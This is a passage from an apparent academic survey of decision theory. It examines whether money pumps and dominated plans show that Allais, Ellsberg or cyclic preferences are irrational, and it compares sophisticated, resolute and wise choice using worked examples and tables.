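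In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Katie Steele criticises this argument and offers a related one in the style of a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss. Steele thinks this version better achieves Hammond's aims. It also depends on the claim that sure losses matter, which some philosophers deny.

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, also study consistency rather than losses. They replace the sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency in a modified version of Savage's axioms, and show that a single probability function then represents the person's beliefs. Someone who satisfies the other axioms but has Ellsberg preferences must therefore be dynamically inconsistent, since no probability function fits her bets. The theorem does not show how she will choose once she notices this, or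 whether she will lose anything as a result. Nor does it show that she should maximise expected utility, because a person can have a probability for every event and still weight those probabilities as Buchak's chooser does.

### Theorems about losses

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) divides independence into two properties. Under replacement separability, if a chooser would replace one prize with another on some branch of a lottery, she would do so regardless of what is on the other branches. Under mixture separability, she prefers one prize to another on a branch exactly when she prefers it in a direct choice.

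The Allais preferences violate replacement separability. On the branch with tickets 1 to 11, the chooser prefers the sure million if the other tickets pay $1M, but the gamble if they pay nothing. The chooser who took the $380,000 violates mixture separability. She prefers a certain million to an even chance of $3M, but before a coin toss that decides whether she gets either option, she prefers the plan to gamble.

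According to Elga and Gustafsson's summary, Machina shows that violating either property can lead to a dominated plan. Lotito reads Machina's basic argument as being about what this report calls naive choosers, who make a plan, reconsider it at each node by looking only at what lies ahead, and then abandon it. Machina also objects that sophisticated choice can produce different results in strategically equivalent trees and can lead people to refuse free information. Karni and Safra interpret this refusal as a precommitment by the person's present self against her later ones.

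In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) studies sophisticated choosers. His theorem assumes lotteries with given probabilities, stochastic dominance and full backward induction. According to Elga and Gustafsson, it also assumes that the chooser treats a compound lottery as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same odds and satisfies a continuity condition. Under these assumptions, a chooser whose preferences violate independence is open to what Seidenfeld calls sequential incoherence, meaning that her choices lead to a lottery that she ranked, at the outset, below something she could have guaranteed herself by choosing differently.

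The Allais chooser who pays $9,000 is sequentially incoherent because she could have guaranteed herself the full million. The chooser who took $380,000 in Karni and Safra's tree also gave up a plan she liked better, but she is not sequentially incoherent. That plan offered only a chance of $3M, so she could not have guaranteed herself more than $380,000.

Seidenfeld preferred to give up ordering because, according to the editors' note, he thought the philosopher Isaac Levi's way of doing so does not lead to the same incoherence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also conclude that independence is necessary to prevent a form of Dutch book in sequential problems. They then consider what happens when ordering is given up instead.

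### When every self would have preferred the naive result

Karni and Safra treat a person as a series of players, one at each choice node. They call her plan behaviourally consistent if it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player does the best she can given what the later players will do. In their tree, the first player does better with such a plan than with naive choice, because she takes A instead of ending up with the mixture of B and D. They applied the idea to auctions with rising bids and to the problem of when to stop.

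Valentino Dardanoni showed in 1990 that foresight can also make things worse. In one of his examples, as Lotito reports, behavioural consistency leads to a result that is Pareto-dominated by the result of naive choice, meaning it is worse for at least one of the players and better for none. Paul Grout had found something similar in 1982 for choices without risk, where preferences change over time.

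A simple case without risk shows how this can happen. A student can drop a course in week 1, drop it in week 2, or stay until week 3 and write either a hard essay or an easy one. Her rankings change as follows.

| Week | Her ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hard essay, easy essay, drop in week 1, drop in week 2 |
| 2 | Hard essay, drop in week 2, easy essay, drop in week 1 |
| 3 | Easy essay, hard essay, drop in week 2, drop in week 1 |

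If she is naive, she stays in weeks 1 and 2 because she plans to write the hard essay, but in week 3 she writes the easy one.

If she is sophisticated, she knows in week 1 that she would write the easy essay in week 3, and that in week 2 she would drop the course rather than let that happen. So in week 1 she can only choose between dropping the course now and dropping it a week later, and she drops it now. But in all three weeks she ranks writing the easy essay above dropping the course in week 1, so the naive student does better by every one of her rankings.

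The student ends up with a poor result, even though nobody offers her a soured version of any option, because in week 2 she would give up the easy essay that she would gladly have accepted in week 1. Her preferences change, so the example has no bearing on whether they are rational at any one time. Dardanoni extended Grout's finding to people whose preferences stay the same but who face risk.

### Avoiding pumps without consistent preferences

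Inconsistent preferences may often lead to losses, but someone who avoids losses need not have consistent preferences. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. The behaviour they describe also meets a requirement they call maximal opportunism, so their result does not depend on avoiding pumps by refusing every trade.

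A person whose choices between pairs of options run in a circle can still avoid a money pump. Alex could trade computers as he likes but refuse to pay for any computer he has already owned. After two trades he would stop, with a type A computer and $98. Offered a choice between a type C and a type A on another day, he would still pick the type C. His rule makes his choices depend on what he has owned before, which violates separability.

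Cubitt and Sugden identify two further conditions that restore a preference ordering and the sure-thing principle. A defender of expected utility theory who starts from the premise that being pumped is bad therefore has to defend such conditions as well. Avoiding pumps also does not guarantee avoiding dominated plans, since Jaffray's chooser, who makes only moves from undominated plans, never falls into a pump in his sense but can still follow a dominated plan.

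### Ambiguity aversion that fits the tree

Some people who dislike ambiguity are dynamically consistent in a particular tree. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, cite earlier proofs that someone who follows maxmin expected utility is dynamically consistent if and only if her set of probability distributions is rectangular. Roughly, a set is rectangular if combining any probabilities it allows for the news with any probabilities it allows after the news always gives a distribution in the set.

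The cautious chooser's set of probabilities for the Ellsberg urn is not rectangular when she will learn whether the ball is yellow. The chance that the ball is not yellow lies between one-third and one, and so does the chance that it is red given that it is not yellow. She does not let the two vary separately, because their product is the chance of red, which the urn's 30 red balls fix at one-third.

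Bastianello and colleagues propose adding distributions until the set is rectangular. For the urn, this allows every combination, so the chance of red can range from one-ninth to one.

| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $11.11 |
| Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |

With the enlarged set, she prefers a bet on red or yellow to one on black or yellow before the news, and a bet on red to one on black after it. Her preference no longer reverses, so she would not pay to avoid the news. But she now gives no value to a bet on black or yellow, although the contents of the urn guarantee it a two-in-three chance of winning.

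The remedy also depends on what she is going to learn. If she will learn whether the ball is red, her original set is already rectangular, because the chance of red is fixed and the share of black among the rest can be anything. Even with the enlarged set, she may still reverse a preference in another decision tree. She values a $100 bet on either side of a fair coin at $50, more than she would give for a bet on black ($0) or against it ($33.33). These are the two betting preferences in Elga and Gustafsson's argument, so she will reverse a preference when she learns whether "heads" and "black" have the same truth value, and an exploiter can charge her for not finding out.

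## Whether a dominated plan is irrational when the better plan would not be carried out

The chooser with Allais preferences pays $9,000 to have a swap withdrawn, although she could have refused every offer and kept her whole million. Defenders and critics of her preferences agree that a sophisticated chooser would do this, but disagree about whether it shows that she is irrational.

### The argument in premises

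Applied to her case, the argument that Gustafsson gives runs as follows.

1. If she chooses rationally at each node, given her preferences, she pays the $9,000.
2. A rational person who knows what decision problem she faces does not pay for something that she could keep for free by turning down every offer.
3. This decision problem is possible, and in it she could turn down every offer.
4. If certain preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality forbids those preferences in every situation.

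Therefore, rationality forbids her preferences.

The claim that she pays depends on backward induction and separability. Gustafsson calls the rule against paying for what one could keep the Principle of Unexploitability. He calls the step from one possible situation to all situations the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability.

If she pays, she breaks the Principle of Unexploitability. If she does not pay, she makes a choice that she predicts will leave her with L2, which she likes less than $991,000 for certain. She goes wrong either way, so Gustafsson blames the preferences that put her in this position.

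The ban covers only payments to an exploiter. A simpler principle would forbid following any plan when a better version of it is available. Gustafsson thinks this would make clearly rational preferences count as irrational in some problems with infinitely many trades. Suppose someone can claim a prize on any day, and the prize grows by a dollar each day. Whichever day she picks, she would have received more by waiting longer, but wanting more money is not irrational.

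The argument also depends on the sense in which she could turn down every offer. For Gustafsson, a plan is available if the person can follow it intentionally, which means choosing in line with it at every node it leads to while intending to keep to it. One decision at the start need not settle all the later ones.

### The reply that she never had the better option

Isaac Levi denied in 2002 that a better plan is an option if the agent would not carry it out. Rabinowicz explains in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that Levi accepted arguments from sure losses when all the bets are offered at once. Suppose someone thinks that A and B cannot both be true, gives each a probability of one-half, and gives "A or B" a probability of three-quarters. She will pay $50 for a bet that pays $100 if A is true and $50 for a similar bet on B, and she will sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $75.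 She then loses $25 whatever happens. Levi calls her irrational because she could have refused all three bets together.

Someone who faces offers one after another can only predict her later choices at the first node, not make them, and she never picks an option worse than another she has at that moment. Levi compared her loss to a tax on her preferences, and held that a person can be open to such a tax without being irrational.

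The chooser who pays $9,000 fits this description. At the outset she prefers paying to ending up with L2. If she had not paid and the draw had narrowed to eleven tickets, she would have preferred the gamble to the million. To keep the million for free, she would have to refuse two offers at different times, and she cannot make both refusals at once.

Buchak illustrates the point with baseball tickets. Buying a ticket with a dollar-off coupon is better than buying it without one, wherever you sit, but you do nothing wrong by paying full price if you have no coupon. The comparison is not quite fair to the critics, because someone without a coupon lacks something only other people can give her. The chooser with Allais preferences is more like someone who has the coupon in her pocket and knows she won't use it.

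Gustafsson agrees that her first choice seems rational given her preferences, but says he is criticizing the preferences themselves. She cannot make sure of the better plan because she has those preferences. He credits this answer to Steele and uses it to defend the argument against cyclic preferences, but it applies equally to her.

### The tree that Briggs added

In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argued that people who follow her risk-weighted theory can choose rationally over time. She held that naive choosers follow dominated plans, but sophisticated and resolute choosers never follow a plan dominated by another available to them.

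In his lecture slides *Risk*, Briggs (2014) draws two decision trees that help test this. Both use Allais's lotteries L1 and L2, with payoffs of 1,000 units of utility in place of $1M and 2,000 in place of $5M. A plus sign marks a version of a lottery that pays one unit more on every ticket. The chooser, Rhoda, has the risk function r(p) = p².

In one tree, Rhoda can take L2+, with no later choice, or take L1 and be able to switch to L2 if the draw narrows to tickets 1 to 11. If she is naive, she takes L1, planning to keep it, but then switches and ends up with L2, which is worth one unit less than L2+ on every ticket. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the switch and takes L2+, which she values at 991.1, compared with 990.1 for L2. Buchak's defence works here because Rhoda can get L2+ with a single choice.

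In the other tree, Rhoda must choose between L1 and L2, and somebody offers her one extra unit if she first learns whether one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up.

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the news, then choose L1+ | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Decline the news and choose L1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the news, then choose L2+ | 1 | 2,001 | 1,001 | 991.1 |
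| Decline the news and choose L2 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 990.1 |

Accepting the news in effect means choosing L2+, just as accepting it without a bonus meant choosing L2. If she learned that one of tickets 1 to 11 had come up, she would value L2+ at about 1,654 and L1+ at 1,001.

If she declines the news, she can choose L1, which is worth 1,000. So she declines, giving up a unit she would have received on every ticket if she had accepted the news and then chosen L1+.

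No exploiter collects the unit she gives up, so this is a dominated plan but not a money pump by Gustafsson's definition.

Briggs concluded that Buchak's theory allows sophisticated choosers to follow dominated plans. According to Buchak, Briggs also held that doing so is irrational, both because the plan is worse by Rhoda's own standards and because it frustrates the aim of acting with the best consequences.

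### Options at a time

Buchak accepts that it is irrational to follow a plan when an available plan dominates it. Her defence of sophisticated Rhoda therefore depends on the claim that the plan to accept the news and then choose L1+ was not available.

Briggs had anticipated this. Rhoda can accept the news at the first node, and she can choose L1+ at the later node. Doing both would give her L1+. Briggs infers that the plan is available to her even though it is not available at any single time.

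Buchak answers that this conflicts with the reasons for being sophisticated. She describes two views of what an agent is. On the time-slice view, a person is a series of selves, each of which chooses by its own preferences. The present self can influence later selves as it might influence other people, by setting up rewards, removing options or encouraging certain desires, but it cannot choose for them. This view explains why a sophisticated chooser treats her later choices as facts to predict. It also implies that her options are only what she can choose now.

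On the holistic view, the agent is the person as she exists over time, and she can choose whole plans. The plan leading to L1+ is then available to her, and Buchak sees no reason for her to treat her later choices as already fixed. The agent should choose the best plan and carry it out, as a resolute chooser does.

So Buchak thinks Briggs has combined the holistic view of Rhoda's options with the time-slice view of how she should choose. Buchak challenges defenders of expected utility theory to describe a kind of agent for whom this combination makes sense.

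Gustafsson's definition of an available plan can serve as a partial answer. It describes a person who decides at each node by her preferences but can also intend a whole plan and act on it. That description is consistent, but it does not explain why her rationality should be judged by plans that she will not prefer to complete when the time comes.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised a similar difficulty in 2020. As Gustafsson reports it, she distinguished two standards a person might have to meet. The first is that a person should bring about the prospect she most prefers among those still open to her at each moment, which supports backward induction. The second is that she should do well by her preferences over the prospects open at the start, which supports judging her by the whole plan. After the draw has narrowed, someone with Allais preferences cannot meet both, because she would have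 to take the gamble to meet the first and keep the million to meet the second. Thoma saw no reason to adopt both standards.

Gustafsson replies that if she is forced to violate one of the two standards, she is irrational, which is what he set out to prove. He adds that the standards do not conflict in themselves, because they never conflict for people who maximise expected utility. But this shows only that a person can meet both standards, not that everyone must. Gustafsson's ban on paying for what one could keep does have the advantage of being weaker than the principle Thoma criticised, which requires people to choose the same prospects in a decision tree as they would when choosing among all the plans at once.

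Buchak accepts that if she keeps sophisticated choice, she must give up the claim that norms of rationality apply to the person over time.

### Two people in place of one

Buchak supports her defence by replacing the two selves with two people. Both have Rhoda's attitude to risk, but only the second knows whether one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up. The first can either accept the bonus and leave the choice of lottery to the second, or decline it and choose L1 herself. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value to the first person before the draw, and the second is the value to the second person when she knows that one of the eleven tickets has come up.

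| | The second would choose L1+ | The second would choose L2+ |
|---|---|---|
| The first accepts the bonus | 1,001 and 1,001 | 991.1 and about 1,654 |
| The first declines and chooses L1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

The second person would choose L2+, so the first declines the bonus and both get 1,000, though both would have preferred 1,001. According to Buchak, the standard view of such cases is that nobody has been irrational, since each did the best she could given what the other would do. The result is unfortunate, but it is nobody's fault. If a person's successive selves are related as these two people are, then Rhoda has not been irrational at any time either.

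Brian Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) argues that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, and uses this to rebut arguments that draw conclusions about rational preferences from how rational people would behave over time. Hedden later compared money pumps with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

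Gustafsson objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the players wanting different things. In his decision problems, a person's earlier and later selves have the same preferences, and each later self knows what the earlier ones chose, so they ought to be able to coordinate.

This objection needs some care when applied to Allais preferences. The two people in the table rank every lottery the same way, but they disagree about what the second should do because the news changes which lotteries are at stake. Before the draw, the first prefers the plan that leads to L1+. After the news has narrowed the draw, the second prefers to gamble.

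Only the second person is tempted to let the other down, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players are. The first person would accept the bonus if she could trust the second person to choose L1+.

Two expected-utility maximisers with the same utilities and initial probabilities would never be in this position if they updated by Bayes' rule, for the same reason that a single one never wants to abandon her best plan. With the payoffs in the table and r(p) = p, both would want the second person to choose L2+, which is worth 1,091 before the draw, so the first would accept the bonus. The two Rhodas' problem therefore comes from their shared attitude to risk, since having two choosers is not enough to cause it.

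This supports Gustafsson's claim that the loss comes from the structure of the preferences, but it does not follow that the preferences are irrational. Two people with different tastes may also do worse together than two people who agree, and we do not usually conclude that either has irrational tastes.

A single chooser also differs from two people in who bears the loss. When the two Rhodas miss the bonus, each can complain about the other, but a single chooser who pays $9,000 can complain only about herself, because she is also the one who would have taken the swap. If this unity matters, that is a reason to judge her by her whole plan. But Buchak can accept that. She suggests that anyone convinced that a person's selves are more closely united than different people should prefer resolute choice, which lets Rhoda keep her preferences and collect the bonus. Unity over time therefore counts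 against sophisticated choice at least as much as against Allais preferences.

### Blaming the preferences or the way of choosing

A sophisticated chooser who maximises expected utility never pays the $9,000, and neither does a resolute chooser with Allais preferences. So we cannot tell from the loss alone whether Allais preferences or sophisticated choice is at fault.

Gustafsson blames the chooser's preferences because he thinks she has to decide at each node by looking only at what lies ahead. If he is right, her preferences are the only thing she can change. Defenders of resolute choice reject that premise and blame her way of choosing, while Levi blames neither.

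Buchak thinks Rhoda's preferences are rational even though they require her to be either sophisticated or resolute. She considers the objection that merely having such preferences is irrational, because they amount to preferring something worse by Rhoda's own standards. Buchak replies that this would follow only if we judged the preferences partly by what Rhoda would do if she were naive, and she sees no reason to do so.

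To meet Levi's objection, Rabinowicz changes the case so that the person could decide on the whole series of offers at the start, but never thinks to and decides on each offer as it comes. She now has a better option available, as does the person who could have refused three bets at once. He thinks this makes the two cases comparable, so Levi has no grounds for accepting one kind of argument and rejecting the other.

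Rabinowicz nevertheless doubts that either kind of argument shows that preferences or beliefs are irrational in themselves. In all his examples, the exploiter succeeds only because the person decides on the offers one by one. He concludes that such arguments support conditional advice: anyone who wants to be able to make decisions separately had better satisfy the constraints that keep her from being exploited. The advice is more useful when the decisions are spread over time, because it is usually harder to make them all together.

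On this reading, the chooser with Allais preferences has a practical reason to change either her preferences or her habit of deciding piecemeal. The strength of that reason depends on how much she values her attitude to risk and how hard she finds it to settle on a whole plan. Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that it would be unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what that required. He still thinks transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, but its defenders would need a different argument for it.

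Most people would call the saver who pays for a lay-by prudent. Unlike the Allais chooser's preferences, hers change over time. This difference may affect whether a loss reveals a flaw in the preferences, but it does not make the decision to pay any less sensible at the time.

### Trees she may never meet

Few people will ever be asked to pay to have a swap withdrawn when the swap depends on a numbered ticket. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected to arguments from exploitation because a person may think she is unlikely ever to face the set-up.

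Gustafsson answers that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation she happens to be in, just as many philosophers deny that moral blame can depend on luck. A person with Allais preferences who never meets an exploiter has the same preferences as one who does, so if those preferences are irrational in the person who meets an exploiter, they are also irrational in the person who doesn't.

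This also explains why Gustafsson does not mind if people with such preferences usually do well. His argument does not predict how much anyone will lose. Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences can have good effects, and Etchart-Vincent suggested that competition among exploiters would bring down the price. Gustafsson replies that competition would reduce what each exploiter earns, but the victims would still lose their money.

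Gustafsson's principle applies when a person's preferences force her to violate a requirement of rationality. This answers a possible objection, that almost any preferences could be costly in a strange enough situation. If a rich eccentric fined everybody who maximises expected utility, the people he fined would only be unlucky, because paying an unavoidable fine violates no requirement of rationality.

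The principle therefore helps him only if paying the $9,000 is itself irrational. If it is, the chooser's readiness to pay reveals a flaw even if nobody ever asks her to. If Levi is right that the payment is only a tax, it matters a great deal how often she will have to pay it, and someone who will never be asked to pay has no reason to change her preferences.

Other preferences could never lead to a loss because the necessary choices are impossible. In the philosopher John Broome's example, a traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two choices, because staying would then be cowardly. So far he is consistent, since staying at home is a different outcome in each comparison. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. His preferences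 now form a cycle, but he can never face that last comparison as a choice, because if he could choose mountaineering, Rome would not be the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson replies that the traveller may rationally care about whether he would be a coward, but not about what the alternative was. He could be offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, so an exploiter could in principle set up the trades.

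Some of the relevant decision trees are less far-fetched. Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, considers a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Someone with the risk function p² and utility linear in money would make the same choices. A single bet is worth −$25 to such a person, while a hundred together are worth more than $4,000, because they gain $5,000 on average and the chance of an overall loss is below 0.5%.

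Suppose he can accept or refuse one bet a day for a hundred days, and sees the result of each before the next. If he is sophisticated, he predicts that he would refuse on the last day whatever had happened before. He would therefore refuse on the day before as well, and so on back to the first day, so he never bets. He would pay more than $4,000 to be bound to all hundred bets, although he could accept every one of them without paying. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale with just three bets, which together are worth about $9 to him.

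Thoma points out that people face repeated risks of this kind all the time, such as when they choose between a reliable way to get to work and a less reliable one that may be quicker, or between a bland lunch and one that could be very good or very bad. A sophisticated chooser who always takes the safe option can miss a large and almost certain gain over the years, even if nobody charges him a fee.

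But most such series of bets have no known last day, and backward induction has to start from one. Thoma argues that if the chooser always thinks it likely enough that several more bets will follow, even sophisticated choice may recommend accepting today's bet, and he would not need to pay anyone to bind him.

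## Carrying out the better plan: resolute choice, wise choice and cooperation over time

A resolute chooser with Allais preferences plans to refuse every offer, so she does not pay the $9,000. If the draw narrows to eleven tickets, she refuses the swap, even though she would prefer the gamble to her million if she looked only ahead. She keeps the whole million whichever ticket comes up.

McClennen argued for resolute choice partly because sophisticated choosers are vulnerable to losses of this kind. The table compares resolute and sophisticated choice in some of the earlier decision problems, with initial valuations in brackets.

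| Decision problem | Sophisticated chooser | Resolute chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, upfront pump | Pays a fee to keep contract A | Gets A, B or C without paying |
| Allais, standard pump | Keeps L2 (0.9901) | Pays $1,000 for L1 and keeps it (0.999) |
| Allais, later swap | Pays $9,000 and keeps the rest (0.991) | Keeps $1M (1) |
| Allais, coin toss with an opening offer | Pays $500 (0.3045) | Trades only after tails (0.308) |
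| Ellsberg, coin and urn | Takes the bet D ($34.33) | Bets on black after heads and yellow after tails ($35.33) |

In the standard Allais pump the resolute chooser does pay for the first swap, because she can count on herself to refuse the second.

With cyclic preferences, resoluteness helps only if some plan is worth adopting. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person could find an acceptable option when offered all of them at once, and vicious if she could not. The job candidate avoids the dean's money pump if she finds A, B and C acceptable but not A−. If she rejects each contract because she prefers another, she has no plan to stick to. McClennen ruled out this case by assuming that a rational way of evaluating options always leaves at least one acceptable.

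A resolute chooser has to give up separability. Jaffray shows this with a variation on his coin-and-urn example. In the original tree, she bets on black after heads because she would have bet on yellow after tails, and the two bets together give her a known one-in-three chance. If the tails branch offers a bet on black instead of yellow, her best plan is to bet on red after either result. After heads, she faces the same two bets as before but picks the other one, because the bets she would have been offered after tails have changed.

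### Risks already borne

Machina, who also showed how violations of independence can lead to dominated plans, reached a similar result by letting past risks affect later choices. In Lotito's account, Machina holds that a risk someone has run but that did not come about is "consumed" but still relevant. At a choice node, the chooser should therefore include the branches she did not go down in the prospects she compares.

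For the chooser with the risk function p², this works as follows once the draw has narrowed to eleven tickets.

| Prize on the other 89 tickets | Value of taking $1M | Value of taking the gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 1 | 0.9901 | $1M |
| $0 | 0.0121 | 0.02 | The gamble |

These are the values of L1 to L4 before the draw. She ranks the plans at the node as she ranked them at the outset, so her preference never reverses and nobody can charge her for binding her to a plan. Lotito regards this as substantially the same model as McClennen's. One difference is that Machina's rule requires her only to remember which risks she has run, not to have adopted a plan. The rule also needs a starting date to settle which of her past risks still count.

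Machina defended the idea with an example that Gustafsson retells. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, which seems perfectly rational. But if the mother considered only who might get the treat from now on, she would prefer to toss again, and would keep tossing forever.

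Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Suppose the mother gives the fair outcome a utility of 10 and the unfair one a utility of 8. Tossing is then worth 10 and picking a child is worth 8. After heads, giving the treat to Abigail is worth 10 and giving it to Benjamin is worth 8. Tossing the coin and following the result therefore maximises expected utility, and the mother can choose this way by looking only ahead, because the outcomes ahead differ in fairness.

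The same treatment does not rescue the chooser who cares only about prizes. If losing hurts more after passing up a sure million, we can count that disappointment as part of the outcome, but then her choices may fit expected utility theory. If it does not hurt more, the 89 tickets have no effect on her that the outcome could include. Machina's talk of consumption suggests comparing a past risk to a past meal. Someone who had fish for lunch may not want it again for dinner, and nobody asks her to choose as if she had skipped lunch. But lunch has left her tired of fish. A defender of Machina has to hold that a past risk can matter without having any such effect, which supporters of separability deny.

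### Acting against a present preference

Gustafsson asks how a resolute chooser gets herself to refuse the swap. She might refuse it even though she prefers to take it. He objects that her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so if she prefers to swap, all things considered, refusing is irrational.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that she has a reason to refuse, because following the plan leaves her better off than she would have been without it. Here she has $1M instead of the $991,000 she would have kept by paying. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that the $991,000 is no longer on offer, and by following the plan now she gives up the gamble.

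A defender of resolute choice can reply that a person may judge a series of choices as a whole, and that refusing the swap belongs to the series that is best by her initial ranking. Gustafsson's objection will not persuade someone who reasons this way, because it relies on the separability she rejects. But she still has to explain why her earlier ranking should override her later one when neither rests on a mistake.

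### Changing the preference or losing the ability to deviate

McClennen himself argued in 1990 that adopting a plan changes what the chooser later prefers. By the time someone offers her the swap, she prefers to keep her million. Gustafsson thinks this concedes his point, because if she must replace her preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones still seem irrational. He is also untroubled by the fact that people in experiments do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly, since people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the argument's lesson.

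But the change may be smaller than this suggests. Before the draw she still prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, so she still violates independence. She would also still take the gamble if she were offered the same choice with no earlier plan in place. She makes an exception only at a node that her plan covers, so she has only stopped ranking the gamble and the million the same way in every situation.

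Someone might add that people often have no settled preference until they face a choice, so they give up nothing by forming one that suits their plan. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank the options if one compared them, and a person may already have that disposition before comparing them.

McClennen later suggested that adopting a plan might also make it impossible to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it. Defenders could appeal to a looser sense of ability, in which a person cannot do what she cannot bring herself to do, such as read a friend's diary. But in that sense the sophisticated chooser cannot refuse the gamble, because she cannot bring herself to. Refusing every offer was then never an option for her, as Levi maintained, and her $9,000 is no evidence that she should have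 been resolute.

### Charging for resolve

Gustafsson has a further objection to both answers. If the chooser can revise her preferences or bind herself at the outset, she has an extra option, like Ulysses' rope, that should appear in the decision tree but is missing from the original. If we add it, we can also attach a cost to it.

Suppose it costs her $9,500 to make herself resolute, and the exploiter asks for $9,000 to withdraw the swap. Paying him is cheaper, so she pays. If becoming resolute costs her only $100, he can charge no more than $100. In general, he can charge up to the cost of becoming resolute or $9,900, whichever is lower. Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible case in which becoming resolute costs enough.

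Rabinowicz rejects the claim that resoluteness changes the decision problem. A resolute agent faces each offer as it comes and decides to refuse it, though she could accept. She does not choose once and then carry out the plan automatically. All her choices are in the original tree, so there is no extra branch to charge her for. An exploiter could charge her for refusing the swap, but then keeping the million for free would no longer have been an option.

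This reply works better for a chooser who sticks to her plan than for one who has to change her preferences first. If changing them takes effort, that effort is a loss to her even when nobody else gains from it.

### Caring about the plan itself

McClennen also considered that the chooser might have a second-order preference for steadfastness. She still prefers the gamble to the million, but she also has a preference about which of her preferences to act on, and this makes her keep to her plan. Gustafsson, following Steele, answers that expected utility theory applies to what she prefers overall. If steadfastness matters to her, the outcomes should include whether she kept her plan, so at the node she is choosing between the gamble with a broken plan and the million with a kept one.

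She can accept this description and still keep the million. A defender might say that it hides the conflict she feels, as it would for a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving did not move him, but the important question is whether she may rationally care about having kept her plan.

Gustafsson thinks not. Her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the later node, and the mere fact that she once decided on it gives her no reason to continue. He makes a similar point about the desire to avoid being money-pumped. In the standard pump against cyclic preferences, the candidate has already given up contract A when the dean offers to sell it back, so its loss is a sunk cost.

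In the upfront pump, the dean asks for the fee before the candidate has lost anything. Gustafsson argues that a wish not to be pumped is no better there. Once she has declined to pay, she can no longer be pumped, so the wish gives her no reason to refuse the later offers and she will take B. Since she can foresee this, she should regard A as a cost that will be sunk.

That argument does not apply to someone who cares about keeping to her plan, because this concern gives her a reason to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson's case against her must rely on his claim that the concern is irrational. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about. Robert Nozick argued that sunk costs should sometimes count, and plenty of people take satisfaction in following through. If a mother may care about a fair toss, it is not obvious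 why these people may not care about following through. One difference is that unfairness wrongs a child, whereas a lottery player who changes her mind wrongs nobody.

### Whether rationality requires resoluteness

Rabinowicz considers resoluteness desirable but denies that rationality requires it. He regards it as a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees, can improve by training and may partly inherit. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it. She has to take into account whether she can control her later choices, but she may decide just as rationally if she cannot.

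He compares her to a married couple who share their property but trade separately. Suppose the husband prefers z to y, while his wife prefers y to x and x to z. A dealer trades the wife y for x, then the husband z for y, and finally the wife x for z, charging a fee each time. The couple end up with x again and less money, although neither has cyclic preferences and both knew what was going on. They would do better if they coordinated, but Rabinowicz does not think either of them has been irrational.

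The argument from success is also open to question. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek describes a risk-free case where a sophisticated planner gets her second choice and a resolute one gets her first, so success seems to settle which method is rational. He then presents an objection by the philosopher David Velleman. Success may be the right test for an action or a plan, but using it to choose a method of choice begs the question, because that would itself be a practical choice, which the method would have to govern. Verbeek concludes that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be acceptable in some circumstances, and that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify any of them.

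Bermúdez argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that making room for resoluteness and commitment creates a conflict between two tasks of a theory of rationality, guiding action and assessing it.

### Wise choice

Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposes wise choice, which combines foresight with some room for resolve. A wise chooser considers all the plans in the tree, keeps those she expects she would carry out if she adopted them, and picks the best of these. A sophisticated chooser does something similar but assumes that adopting a plan will not affect her later preferences, while a wise chooser considers whether it will.

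Wise choice therefore assumes neither separability nor reduction to normal form, the principle that a plan is acceptable in a decision tree exactly when it would be acceptable if the chooser could settle everything with a single choice. Resolute choosers accept reduction to normal form, and sophisticated choosers reject it.

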